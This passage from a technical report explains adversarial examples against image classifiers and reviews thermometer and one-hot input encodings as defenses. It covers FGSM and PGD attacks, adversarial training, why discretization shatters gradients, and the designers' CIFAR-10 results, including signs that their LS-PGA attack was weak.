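# Thermometer encoding and input discretization as defenses against adversarial examples

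## Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Input discretization defenses replace each pixel value with one of a small number of levels, or with a binary code for its level, before the image reaches the classifier. They are meant to remove small malicious changes to the pixels. Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Thermometer Encoding*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, and reported large gains. Other researchers soon broke it, along with simpler rounding schemes.

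Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original image x under some distance measure and that the model assigns to a class other than the true class of x.

The change can be very small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered each pixel of a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, gave it a different label. They also trained a much simpler model, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. After they shifted the pixels by a quarter of the range from black to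 white, it got 99% wrong, though a person can still read the altered digits.

### The budget and the attacker's knowledge

"Slightly" needs a number. Work on discretization mostly uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

An attacker with budget ε may change every pixel value in the image by up to ε. A color pixel has three values, one each for red, green and blue. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, but image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and papers give budgets on either scale. The most common budget is 8/255, or 0.0314, which Athalye and colleagues write as 0.031 (8/256) and others write as ε = 8.

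Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker whose budget allows changing each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform gray square. No classifier can tell what the original image showed from that square, so high accuracy at such a budget means that the attack was poor.

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights and the defense. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains that the assumption is meant to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a different model, often a substitute they built, and tries it on the target. This works surprisingly often and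 needs no gradients from the target. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how the defense works.

### The datasets

Six image collections recur in the experiments on discretization:

- MNIST consists of grayscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and its usual budget is 0.3. So large a budget is reasonable because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink.
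- Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, attack it with a budget of 0.1.
- CIFAR-10 consists of color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and ships, with a usual budget of 8/255.
- SVHN consists of digits cropped from color photographs of house numbers.
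- GTSRB consists of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, in varied light and against busy backgrounds; Chen and colleagues use 8/255 here too.
- ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, of which experiments usually use about a thousand categories, with a budget of 4/255.

The figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are those used by *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the true label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still treats 8/255 as standard for CIFAR-10. Some tests use smaller budgets, so a robustness figure means little unless its budget is stated. For example, when Chen and colleagues test discretization on networks with ordinary training, they allow the attacker only 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255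 on ImageNet.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but an attack may also fail because it is weak. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value could be zero even when the measured figure is 80%. Certificates, which are proofs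 that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given image, give a lower bound that is often far below the true value.

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if an image counts as robust only when it survives all of them. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test images. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and so does their average, but the model's actual robust accuracy is zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring image by image for this reason.

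### One step along the gradient

Most attacks reuse the machinery of training. A network has a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model with weights θ gives the true label y of image x a lower probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, by backpropagation, and moves the weights so as to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so as to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

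$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The method moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, whichever direction raises the loss. It ignores the size of each gradient entry because the maximum norm limits each pixel separately, so moving an unimportant pixel less would not let the attacker move another pixel more.

Take an "image" of three pixels, x = (0.55, 0.45, 0.75), and a linear classifier with the score

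$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$$

which answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The image is a cat, and the score is 1.10 − 1.35 + 0.75 = 0.50, so the classifier is right. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), the loss is 0.47 and its gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38). The signs are (−1, +1, −1). With a budget of 0.1, FGSM gives x′ = (0.45, 0.55, 0.65). The new score is 0.90 − 1.65 + 0.65 = −0.10, the loss is 0.74, and the answer is "dog".

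The score fell by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 6). For a linear classifier, this is the largest drop that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Random noise is much less effective because, of the eight ways to move each of the three pixels up or down by 0.1, only this one makes the score negative.

The damage also grows with the size of the image. If the weights have average size m and the image has n pixels, the score shifts by εmn. With the same average size of 2, a 784-pixel MNIST image would allow a shift of 157 instead of 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they, too, behave almost linearly, an idea that later motivated thermometer encoding.

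### Many small steps

Almost linear is not linear, though. The gradient at x describes the slope at x, and by the time a pixel has moved by the full budget the slope may be quite different. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they took steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, using seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. In each case the steps add up to more than the budget, which leaves the attack some room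 to change direction.

Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was missing perturbed images with much higher loss. For each of several test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. This is reasonable for the ordinary networks they tested, but it depends on gradients being useful for finding images with higher loss.

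### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used the same attack to build a defense. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even at the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights as usual using the perturbed images and their correct labels. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because adversarial examples found against earlier weights may not fool the updated model.

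The table gives the accuracy of the two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

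Each column shows one network under different attacks. On CIFAR-10, testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. Transfer attacks are even weaker. When the adversarial examples came from a copy of the network with ordinary training, accuracy fell only to 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on clean images.

Making a model robust lowers its clean accuracy. The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, compared with 87.3% here. The loss has since shrunk but remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all tested at 8/255, and reports averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

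The robustness gained from adversarial training also depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut a network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples have no robustness to PGD. FGSM supplies one perturbed version of each image at a time, and training lowers the loss there. The network can lower that loss by becoming stable over the whole region within the budget, but it can also memorize what FGSM perturbations look like or change its gradient near x so that the single step leads somewhere harmless. In the last two cases, other adversarial examples within the budget still fool the network. The problem fades at small budgets because the loss is nearly linear over such short distances, so FGSM lands close to where PGD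 would. The pattern is general enough that NIST describes the field as having a history of defenses that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

### Why a step function stops the gradient

Discretization interferes with all of these attacks at a single point. Suppose that a defense rounds each pixel to 0 or 1:

$$q(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

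The graph of q is flat, then jumps, then is flat again. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 0.5 itself, where it has no slope. Backpropagation multiplies slopes along the path from the loss back to the pixel, so it now multiplies by zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} \cdot \frac{dq_i}{dx_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} \cdot 0 = 0$$

When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image and PGD never leaves its starting point. A researcher who runs either attack on the defended model will therefore measure accuracy close to that on clean images.

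Yet rounding may leave all the adversarial examples in place. If the three-pixel classifier rounds its input first, the cat (0.55, 0.45, 0.75) becomes (1, 0, 1), and its score rises from 0.50 to 3, which looks much safer. But the perturbed image (0.45, 0.55, 0.65) becomes (0, 1, 1), with a score of −2. The classifier still outputs "dog", and rounding has increased the perturbation's effect on the score from 0.6 to 5. An attacker can find this perturbation by computing the gradient without the rounding step, as above, and then using the resulting image against the classifier with rounding.

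The defense would have worked for the image (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). None of its pixels is within 0.1 of the threshold, so no perturbation within the budget changes the rounded image, and no attack can succeed. The gradient is zero for both this image and the previous one, so it can't be used to tell which is vulnerable.

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient that is missing or wrong for such reasons a shattered gradient, and they list several warning signs. A transfer attack should not beat a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker could have used the transferred image too. An attack with many steps should not do worse than one with a single step. Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. A much larger perturbation budget should clearly raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%. If results on a defended model violate any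 of these expectations, the attack is probably failing because it lacks a usable gradient. To get one, Athalye and colleagues keep the real step function when running the model and substitute a smooth function when computing the gradient.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, such as those that quantize their inputs. Its standard tests rely heavily on gradients and would overestimate these models' robustness, while attacks that do work have to be adapted to each defense. Croce and colleagues, who give the quantization example, knew of no defense that relied on zero gradients alone and achieved competitive robustness.

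## How thermometer and one-hot encodings work, and why they were expected to help

In 2017 Jacob Buckman, Aurko Roy, Colin Raffel and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain proposed replacing each pixel value with a vector of bits, rather than rounding it to another number, and training the classifier on the bits. The proposal grew out of the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that attributed adversarial examples to near-linear behavior. Buckman and colleagues presented it at a workshop on machine deception at the NIPS conference in 2017 and as a poster at ICLR in 2018. Google filed a provisional patent application on October 27, 2017, and the US patent office granted the patent on June 7, 2022. The patent, *Increasing security of neural networks by discretizing neural network inputs* (Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2022), claims the thermometer code for color images but not the one-hot code.

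### From pixel value to code

Both codes start by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into k equal buckets, with thresholds at 1/k, 2/k and so on. The bucket number of a pixel value x is the first threshold that x does not exceed:

$$b(x) = \min\{\, j \in \{1,\dots,k\} : x \le j/k \,\}$$

The workshop paper has "largest" where this formula has the minimum. Using the largest index would put every pixel in bucket k, and the paper's examples show that the smallest index is meant. With ten levels, 0.13 falls in bucket 2 because it lies between 0.1 and 0.2, while 0.66 falls in bucket 7 and 0.92 in bucket 10.

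The one-hot code has a single 1, at the position of the bucket. The thermometer code has a 1 for every threshold that the pixel exceeds:

$$o_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = b(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad t_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > j/k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Pixel value | Bucket | Rounded to the middle of its bucket | One-hot code | Thermometer code | Thermometer code as first published |
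|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2 | 0.15 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 | 0111111111 |
| 0.66 | 7 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 | 0000001111 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 0.95 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 | 0000000001 |

The last two columns differ because Buckman and colleagues put a 1 at the pixel's bucket and at every position after it, so brighter pixels have fewer 1s. This report follows Athalye and colleagues, who use more 1s for brighter pixels, like the rising column in a thermometer. Swapping every 0 and 1 turns either version into the other, so the choice doesn't affect the defense. In both versions the tenth bit never changes, because no pixel value exceeds 1, so only nine bits of a ten-level code carry information.

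Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two bits, so they are √2 apart whether the original pixels were black and white or two similar grays. Two thermometer codes differ in as many bits as there are thresholds between the pixel values. For example, the codes for 0.13 and 0.66 differ in five bits, and those for 0.66 and 0.92 differ in three. The number of differing bits therefore reflects the distance between the pixel values, to within about a bucket.

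### What the first layer can compute

The first layer of a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. An ordinary pixel value x with weight w contributes wx, a straight line when plotted against x. Training can change only the slope of that line.

With a one-hot code, all the products but one are zero, and the pixel contributes the weight that belongs to its bucket:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, o_j(x) = w_{b(x)}$$

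The k weights are independent of each other, so the layer can assign any output to each bucket. This lets it compute any step function of the pixel value whose steps fall on the thresholds. Buckman and colleagues compare this to the way a language model looks up a separate row of learned numbers for each word.

A thermometer code gives the layer the same freedom in a different form. The pixel contributes the sum of the weights for all the thresholds it exceeds:

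$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} v_j \, t_j(x) = v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_{b(x)-1}$$

Each thermometer weight is the change in output when the pixel crosses one threshold. Suppose the best outputs for four buckets, from dark to bright, are 0, 0, 3 and 1, a pattern that no single weight on the raw pixel value could produce. The one-hot weights are these outputs, and the thermometer weights are the differences between consecutive outputs, 0, 3 and −2. A pixel at 0.6 exceeds the first two thresholds and contributes 0 + 3 = 3, and a pixel at 0.9 exceeds all three and contributes 0 + 3 − 2 = 1. If the darkest bucket needs an output other than 0, the layer's constant term supplies it.

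The first layer of an image classifier usually slides small filters across the image. With encoded input, each position in a filter has its own step function for each color channel, and the filter adds them up. A layer of 16 filters, each three pixels by three with three color channels, has 432 weights, and using 16 levels raises that to 6,912. Buckman and colleagues calculate that 16 levels enlarged their whole networks by only 0.03% on MNIST, 0.08% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on SVHN, and argue that so few extra weights could hardly explain a gain in robustness.

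A running sum converts one code into the other. Bit j of the thermometer code is the sum of all the one-hot bits after position j, and subtracting neighboring thermometer bits recovers the one-hot code:

$$t_j = o_{j+1} + \dots + o_k, \qquad o_j = t_{j-1} - t_j \quad (\text{with } t_0 = 1)$$

A network that takes thermometer-encoded images can therefore be converted into one that takes one-hot images, or the reverse, without changing its output for any image. The encodings differ only in which functions a network learns easily during training.

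Suppose a network takes one training step on an image with a pixel of value 0.66, again with ten levels. With the one-hot code, the step changes the weight for bucket 7 but not those for buckets 6 and 8, so the network learns nothing about slightly darker or brighter pixels. With the thermometer code, the step changes the first six weights by the same amount, d. The output rises by 6d for bucket 7 and everything brighter, by 5d for bucket 6, and by only d for bucket 2, so what the network learns about one gray carries over to similar grays.

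Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Buckman and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, adds to the difference between the two encodings. It shrinks the outputs when applied to one-hot weights, but shrinks the jumps between neighboring buckets when applied to thermometer weights. The designers wanted smaller jumps because neighboring buckets look more alike than distant ones, and they expected the thermometer code to train better for that reason.

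This also conflicts with the other aim, which is to make the first layer strongly nonlinear. A staircase with small, even steps is close to a straight line, and when all the thermometer weights are equal, the layer gives the same output as an ordinary layer applied to a rounded pixel value, up to a constant. The encoding makes a strongly nonlinear first layer possible, but the network still has to learn one during training.

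### The linearity hypothesis

The designers wanted nonlinearity because the 2014 paper showed that an attacker can shift a weighted sum of n pixels by εmn by changing each pixel by ε, where m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are so linear, whereas researchers had until then mostly suspected that nonlinearity was to blame. They based their argument on how people build networks. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of ReLUs is made of linear pieces. Designers choose such units because they are easy to train. Even with S-shaped units, which flatten out at both ends, designers try to keep most inputs in the nearly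 straight middle part.

The paper gives two kinds of evidence that trained networks behave this way. First, when Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range instead of appearing in scattered pockets. The second kind comes from transferring adversarial examples between models, which should make the same mistakes if they all resemble the same linear classifier. The researchers made adversarial digits for a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point, matched the deep network's wrong digit in 54.3% of such cases.

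RBF networks also seemed to show that nonlinearity protects against adversarial examples. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, FGSM still fooled a shallow RBF network on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, against 97.6% for the deep network. But RBF networks generalize poorly, and whenever the researchers built deeper models nonlinear enough to resist the attack, those models failed to fit even the training data. They concluded that, at least with current training methods, there is a trade-off between how easy a model is to optimize and how well it resists perturbation.

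Discrete encoding was meant to avoid a conflict between training and defense. In a workshop talk, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow (2017) said that training requires changes to weights to have large and predictable effects, while defense requires changes to inputs to have small or unpredictable ones. Hidden layers have to meet both requirements, but the input layer doesn't because no weights come before it. Training never has to send a gradient through the encoding to update a weight, so the encoding can be arbitrarily nonlinear while the rest of the network stays easy to train.

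This argument is elegant, but making the effect of a change small is very different from making it unpredictable. There are no adversarial examples if every allowed change has a small effect, whereas merely unpredictable effects may leave them all in place, so that the attacker needs a better way to find them.

Later work on adversarial training suggests that robust networks have the first property, and that they are *more* linear than fragile ones near each image. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from the straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget:

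$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\, L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x) \,\big|$$

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, γ was around 10 for networks trained against one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 for networks trained against four or more. Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on γ and on the size of the predicted change, to make them more linear and flatter. Their best network was 52.81% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, slightly better than ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture.

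The two results are compatible. The change in the loss is at most the straight-line prediction plus γ:

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

A linear model is robust if its weights are small. The 2014 calculation depended on εmn being large, so the danger came from steepness summed over many pixels. Making the loss less linear does not by itself make it less steep. According to Qin and colleagues, highly nonlinear loss surfaces can make gradient attacks fail while the adversarial examples remain.

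The hypothesis has other gaps as an explanation of adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it foundational but notes that it does not easily explain why multi-step attacks beat FGSM, since one step would already be optimal if the loss were truly linear. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds experimentally that vulnerability grows with the number of input dimensions, but also that real cases violate key assumptions of the geometric theories. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. They favor superposition, the idea that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the features interfere.

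### PixelRNN, 256 levels and the difference from rounding

Extreme nonlinearity would be useless if the classifier could no longer learn from its inputs. Buckman and colleagues took the success of PixelRNN as evidence that one-hot codes for the 256 possible pixel values represent input data well. PixelRNN is a network that generates images one pixel at a time, predicting each value from those before it.

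PixelRNN supports this less directly than they suggest, because its 256 categories are outputs, not inputs. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) had the network output a separate probability for each of the 256 values, but fed it ordinary numbers, scaled and centered. Treating the outputs as categories reduced the bits needed to describe each color value on CIFAR-10 to 3.06, from 3.22 with a continuous distribution. Van den Oord and colleagues also point out that the network learned sensible distributions even though nothing in the model specified that 51 and 52 are neighbors. This gave reason to hope that a network could learn the order of the levels from data, but it was still unknown whether one would do so with one-hot inputs, and whether the result would be robust.

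An 8-bit image file has only 256 values per color, so an encoding with 256 levels gives each value its own bucket and loses no information. Rounding to 256 levels would leave the image unchanged and could not affect the classifier. Encoding at 256 levels still changes the model, because the network now applies different weights to each pixel value. Buckman and colleagues single this out as the new element in their proposal. According to their patent, an encoding defends by changing which weights the network uses, and with few levels it may also discard information.

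Rounding can only do the second. Weilin Xu and colleagues had proposed it in 2017, under the name color-depth reduction, as a way to leave the attacker less room. Chen and colleagues write the operation for k levels as

$$T(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}$$

This version spaces the levels from 0 to 1 inclusive, so with ten levels, 0.13 becomes 0.11 instead of 0.15. With either spacing, the output is still a number that the first layer multiplies by a single weight. Rounding removes a perturbation smaller than the distance to the next threshold. But if the perturbation is much larger than a bucket, the rounded pixel changes by about as much as the original did, and the first layer responds almost as linearly as before.

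An encoded pixel can behave better than that if training finds the right steps. Buckman and colleagues plotted the function that one part of the first layer had learned on MNIST after adversarial training with a budget of 0.3. The function was strongly nonlinear, and no change within the budget had much effect on its output when the pixel started at 0 or 1. This is the best evidence that the mechanism can work as its designers intended, but MNIST is an unusually convenient dataset for it because most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1.

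At 256 levels, any protection must come from such learned steps. Every image still gets a different encoding, so an attacker can use every perturbed image that was available before. A change of 8/255 in one pixel flips eight bits of its thermometer code. Chen and colleagues look only at which pixel values are grouped together, and treat thermometer encoding as essentially rounding to fixed levels that don't depend on the data. This accurately describes the information that reaches the network.

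### One pixel at 16 levels

The designers mostly used 16 levels, which makes each bucket 1/16, or 0.0625, wide. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can move a pixel by up to 0.031 in either direction, a range of 0.062, which is only 0.0005 narrower than a bucket. The attacker can therefore push a pixel into a neighboring bucket unless the pixel lies almost exactly in the middle of its bucket, or in the outer half of the darkest or brightest one.

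In an 8-bit image, each bucket holds 16 of the 256 pixel values, and an attacker can shift each value by up to eight in either direction. The lower eight values in a bucket can therefore move into the bucket below, and the upper eight can move into the bucket above. The only values that can't cross a threshold are 0 to 7 and 248 to 255, the darkest and brightest.

For pixels near a threshold, discretization enlarges the perturbation it was meant to remove. A pixel at 0.49 is in bucket 8, just under the threshold at 0.5. If an attacker raises it by 0.02, to 0.51, it moves into bucket 9. Rounding to the middle of the bucket then turns 0.469 into 0.531, a change of 0.0625, which is about three times the attacker's change. The thermometer code gains one more 1. In the one-hot code, the 1 moves over by one place, so the layer uses a different weight, which need not be close to the first. If the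 pixel had started at 0.499, a change of 0.002 would have had the same effect.

Other pixels do benefit. An attacker who wants this pixel brighter gains nothing if it sits at 0.45, because adding 0.031 leaves it in bucket 8. If pixel values are spread evenly, a push of ε in one direction carries a fraction εk of them across a threshold, and each of those jumps by 1/k. For any bucket at least as wide as ε, the average change is therefore

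$$\varepsilon k \times \frac{1}{k} = \varepsilon$$

which is what it would have been without rounding. At 16 levels about half the pixels move twice as far as the budget and the other half stay put. At four levels, an eighth of them move eight times as far. Using fewer levels protects more pixels and exposes the rest to larger jumps, and on evenly spread values the two effects cancel exactly.

Learning the step sizes doesn't avoid this. Suppose the first layer's response to a pixel rises by a total of H from black to white, over 15 thresholds. An attacker who wants to raise the response can push a pixel across any given threshold from eight of the 256 values, so the average gain is 8/256 of H, or about 0.031H, however training distributes the rise. A straight line with the same total rise gives the attacker about as much. If the response falls as well as rises, the attacker can also exploit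 the falls by pushing pixels the other way, and the average gain is larger. The layer still adds up the contributions of all its pixels, so the growth with n that motivated the proposal remains. The encoding itself doesn't reduce the change that reaches later layers, though those layers might compensate for it.

The result is very different when pixel values are not evenly spread, as in MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. The budget there is 0.3, almost ten times as large, so an attacker can cross the four thresholds from 0.0625 to 0.25 when starting from 0, and the four from 0.9375 down to 0.75 when starting from 1. No black or white pixel can reach the seven thresholds in the middle, from 0.3125 to 0.6875. If training puts the entire rise there, the first layer still separates ink from paper perfectly, and the perturbation has no effect on it. Rounding to two levels does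 the same with a single threshold at 0.5 and nothing to learn. With either method, only the gray pixels along the edges of the strokes remain exposed.

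## The designers' own experiments: attacks on discrete inputs and what they found

To test an encoded network, or to train one on adversarial examples, Buckman and colleagues needed an attack that works without a gradient through the encoding. An attacker can still use backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each bit, and can list the buckets that each color value could reach within the budget. The attack must then choose one reachable bucket for every color value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and at 16 levels nearly all of them have two reachable buckets, so there are too many combinations to try them all. Buckman and colleagues devised two ways to search.

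### Discrete gradient ascent

Discrete gradient ascent starts by putting each pixel in a random reachable bucket. At every step it estimates how much the loss would rise if a pixel moved to bucket l, and it moves the pixel to the reachable bucket with the largest estimate:

$$\text{harm}_l = \big(\tau(l) - z_i\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here z_i is the current code of pixel i, τ(l) is the code of bucket l, and the derivative contains one slope for each bit.

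With 16 levels and a budget of 0.3, a black MNIST pixel can reach buckets 1 to 5. If it is currently in bucket 1, brightening it switches on the first four bits one after another. If the slopes of the loss for those bits are 0.2, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the estimated rises in loss for the five buckets are 0, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The attack chooses bucket 5, which has the largest estimated rise, even though stopping at bucket 3 would lower the loss.

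Buckman and colleagues print the difference reversed, as z_i − τ(l), in both the formula and the pseudocode, but still take the maximum. That version would choose bucket 3 and make the image easier to classify. It is almost certainly a misprint, since they write that the attack looks for the bucket likely to do the most harm.

Even with the right sign, the method is crude because each estimate assumes that all the other pixels stay fixed, when thousands may change at once. Buckman and colleagues found it weaker than their other attack in every case and used the other attack for all their results on encoded networks.

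### Logit-space projected gradient ascent

Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) postpones the choice of bucket until the end. It gives each reachable bucket a score, called a logit, and converts a pixel's logits into weights that add up to 1:

$$p_l = \frac{e^{u_l/T}}{\sum_{m} e^{u_m/T}} \qquad \text{(over reachable buckets } m\text{)}$$

This is the softmax function. The temperature T controls how sharp it is: at a low temperature nearly all the weight goes to the bucket with the largest logit, and at a high temperature the buckets share it almost equally. The network receives a blend of the reachable codes in these proportions, so a bit can now take any value between 0 and 1. The loss changes smoothly with the logits, and the attacker can raise it with PGD:

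$$u_l \leftarrow u_l + \xi \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_l}\right)$$

After the last step, each pixel goes into the bucket with its largest logit, and the classifier sees a properly encoded image again.

The logits are initially drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a color value can reach buckets 8 and 9, and their logits start at 0.5 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The two thermometer codes differ only in the eighth bit, so the network receives 0.31 there. If increasing that bit would raise the loss, every step lowers the logit of bucket 8 and raises that of bucket 9. The final choice changes from bucket 8 to bucket 9 only if bucket 9's logit becomes the larger of the two.

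### CIFAR-10

The designers used 16 levels, except when varying that number, and one random start for each attack. On CIFAR-10 they trained a 30-layer residual network and attacked it with seven steps at a budget of 0.031. They tested each adversarially trained network with the same attack and settings they had used to train it.

They also ran transfer attacks from six other networks: unencoded, one-hot and thermometer, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under attack from any of the six.

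| Training | Input | Clean | One-step attack | Seven-step attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unencoded | 94.29% | 46.15% | 1.66% | 3.38% |
| Ordinary | Rounded | 93.49% | 43.89% | 3.57% | 45.37% |
| Ordinary | One-hot | 93.26% | 52.07% | 53.11% | 49.21% |
| Ordinary | Thermometer | 94.22% | 48.50% | 50.50% | 51.03% |
| Adversarial | Unencoded | 87.67% | 59.70% | 41.78% | 50.09% |
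| Adversarial | Rounded | 85.75% | 53.53% | 42.09% | 72.29% |
| Adversarial | One-hot | 88.67% | 68.76% | 67.83% | 60.02% |
| Adversarial | Thermometer | 89.88% | 80.96% | 79.16% | 67.43% |

The adversarially trained thermometer network was 79.16% accurate under attack, nearly twice the 41.78% of the unencoded baseline. Mądry and colleagues had reported 50.0% for the same kind of training, and Buckman and colleagues compare their result with that higher figure in their abstract. Even without adversarial training, the thermometer code seemed to raise accuracy under attack from 1.66% to 50.50%.

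The rounded network's result makes this hard to believe. With 16 levels, it received the same information as the encoded networks, and an attacker could cause exactly the same bucket changes, yet with ordinary training its accuracy under attack was only 3.57%. (Whatever attack the designers used here must have got around the zero gradient of rounding, or accuracy would have stayed near 93%.) So either the extra weights made the encoded networks much more robust even though ordinary training doesn't reward robustness, or LS-PGA was missing adversarial examples.

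The transfer results suggest that LS-PGA is a weak attack. On three of the four encoded networks, at least one transfer attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which never happened on the unencoded and rounded networks. Adversarial examples from the unencoded, adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy of the best thermometer network to 67.96%, and those from a one-hot network lowered it to 67.43%. Athalye and colleagues cite the drop to 67% as a sign that thermometer encoding shatters gradients.

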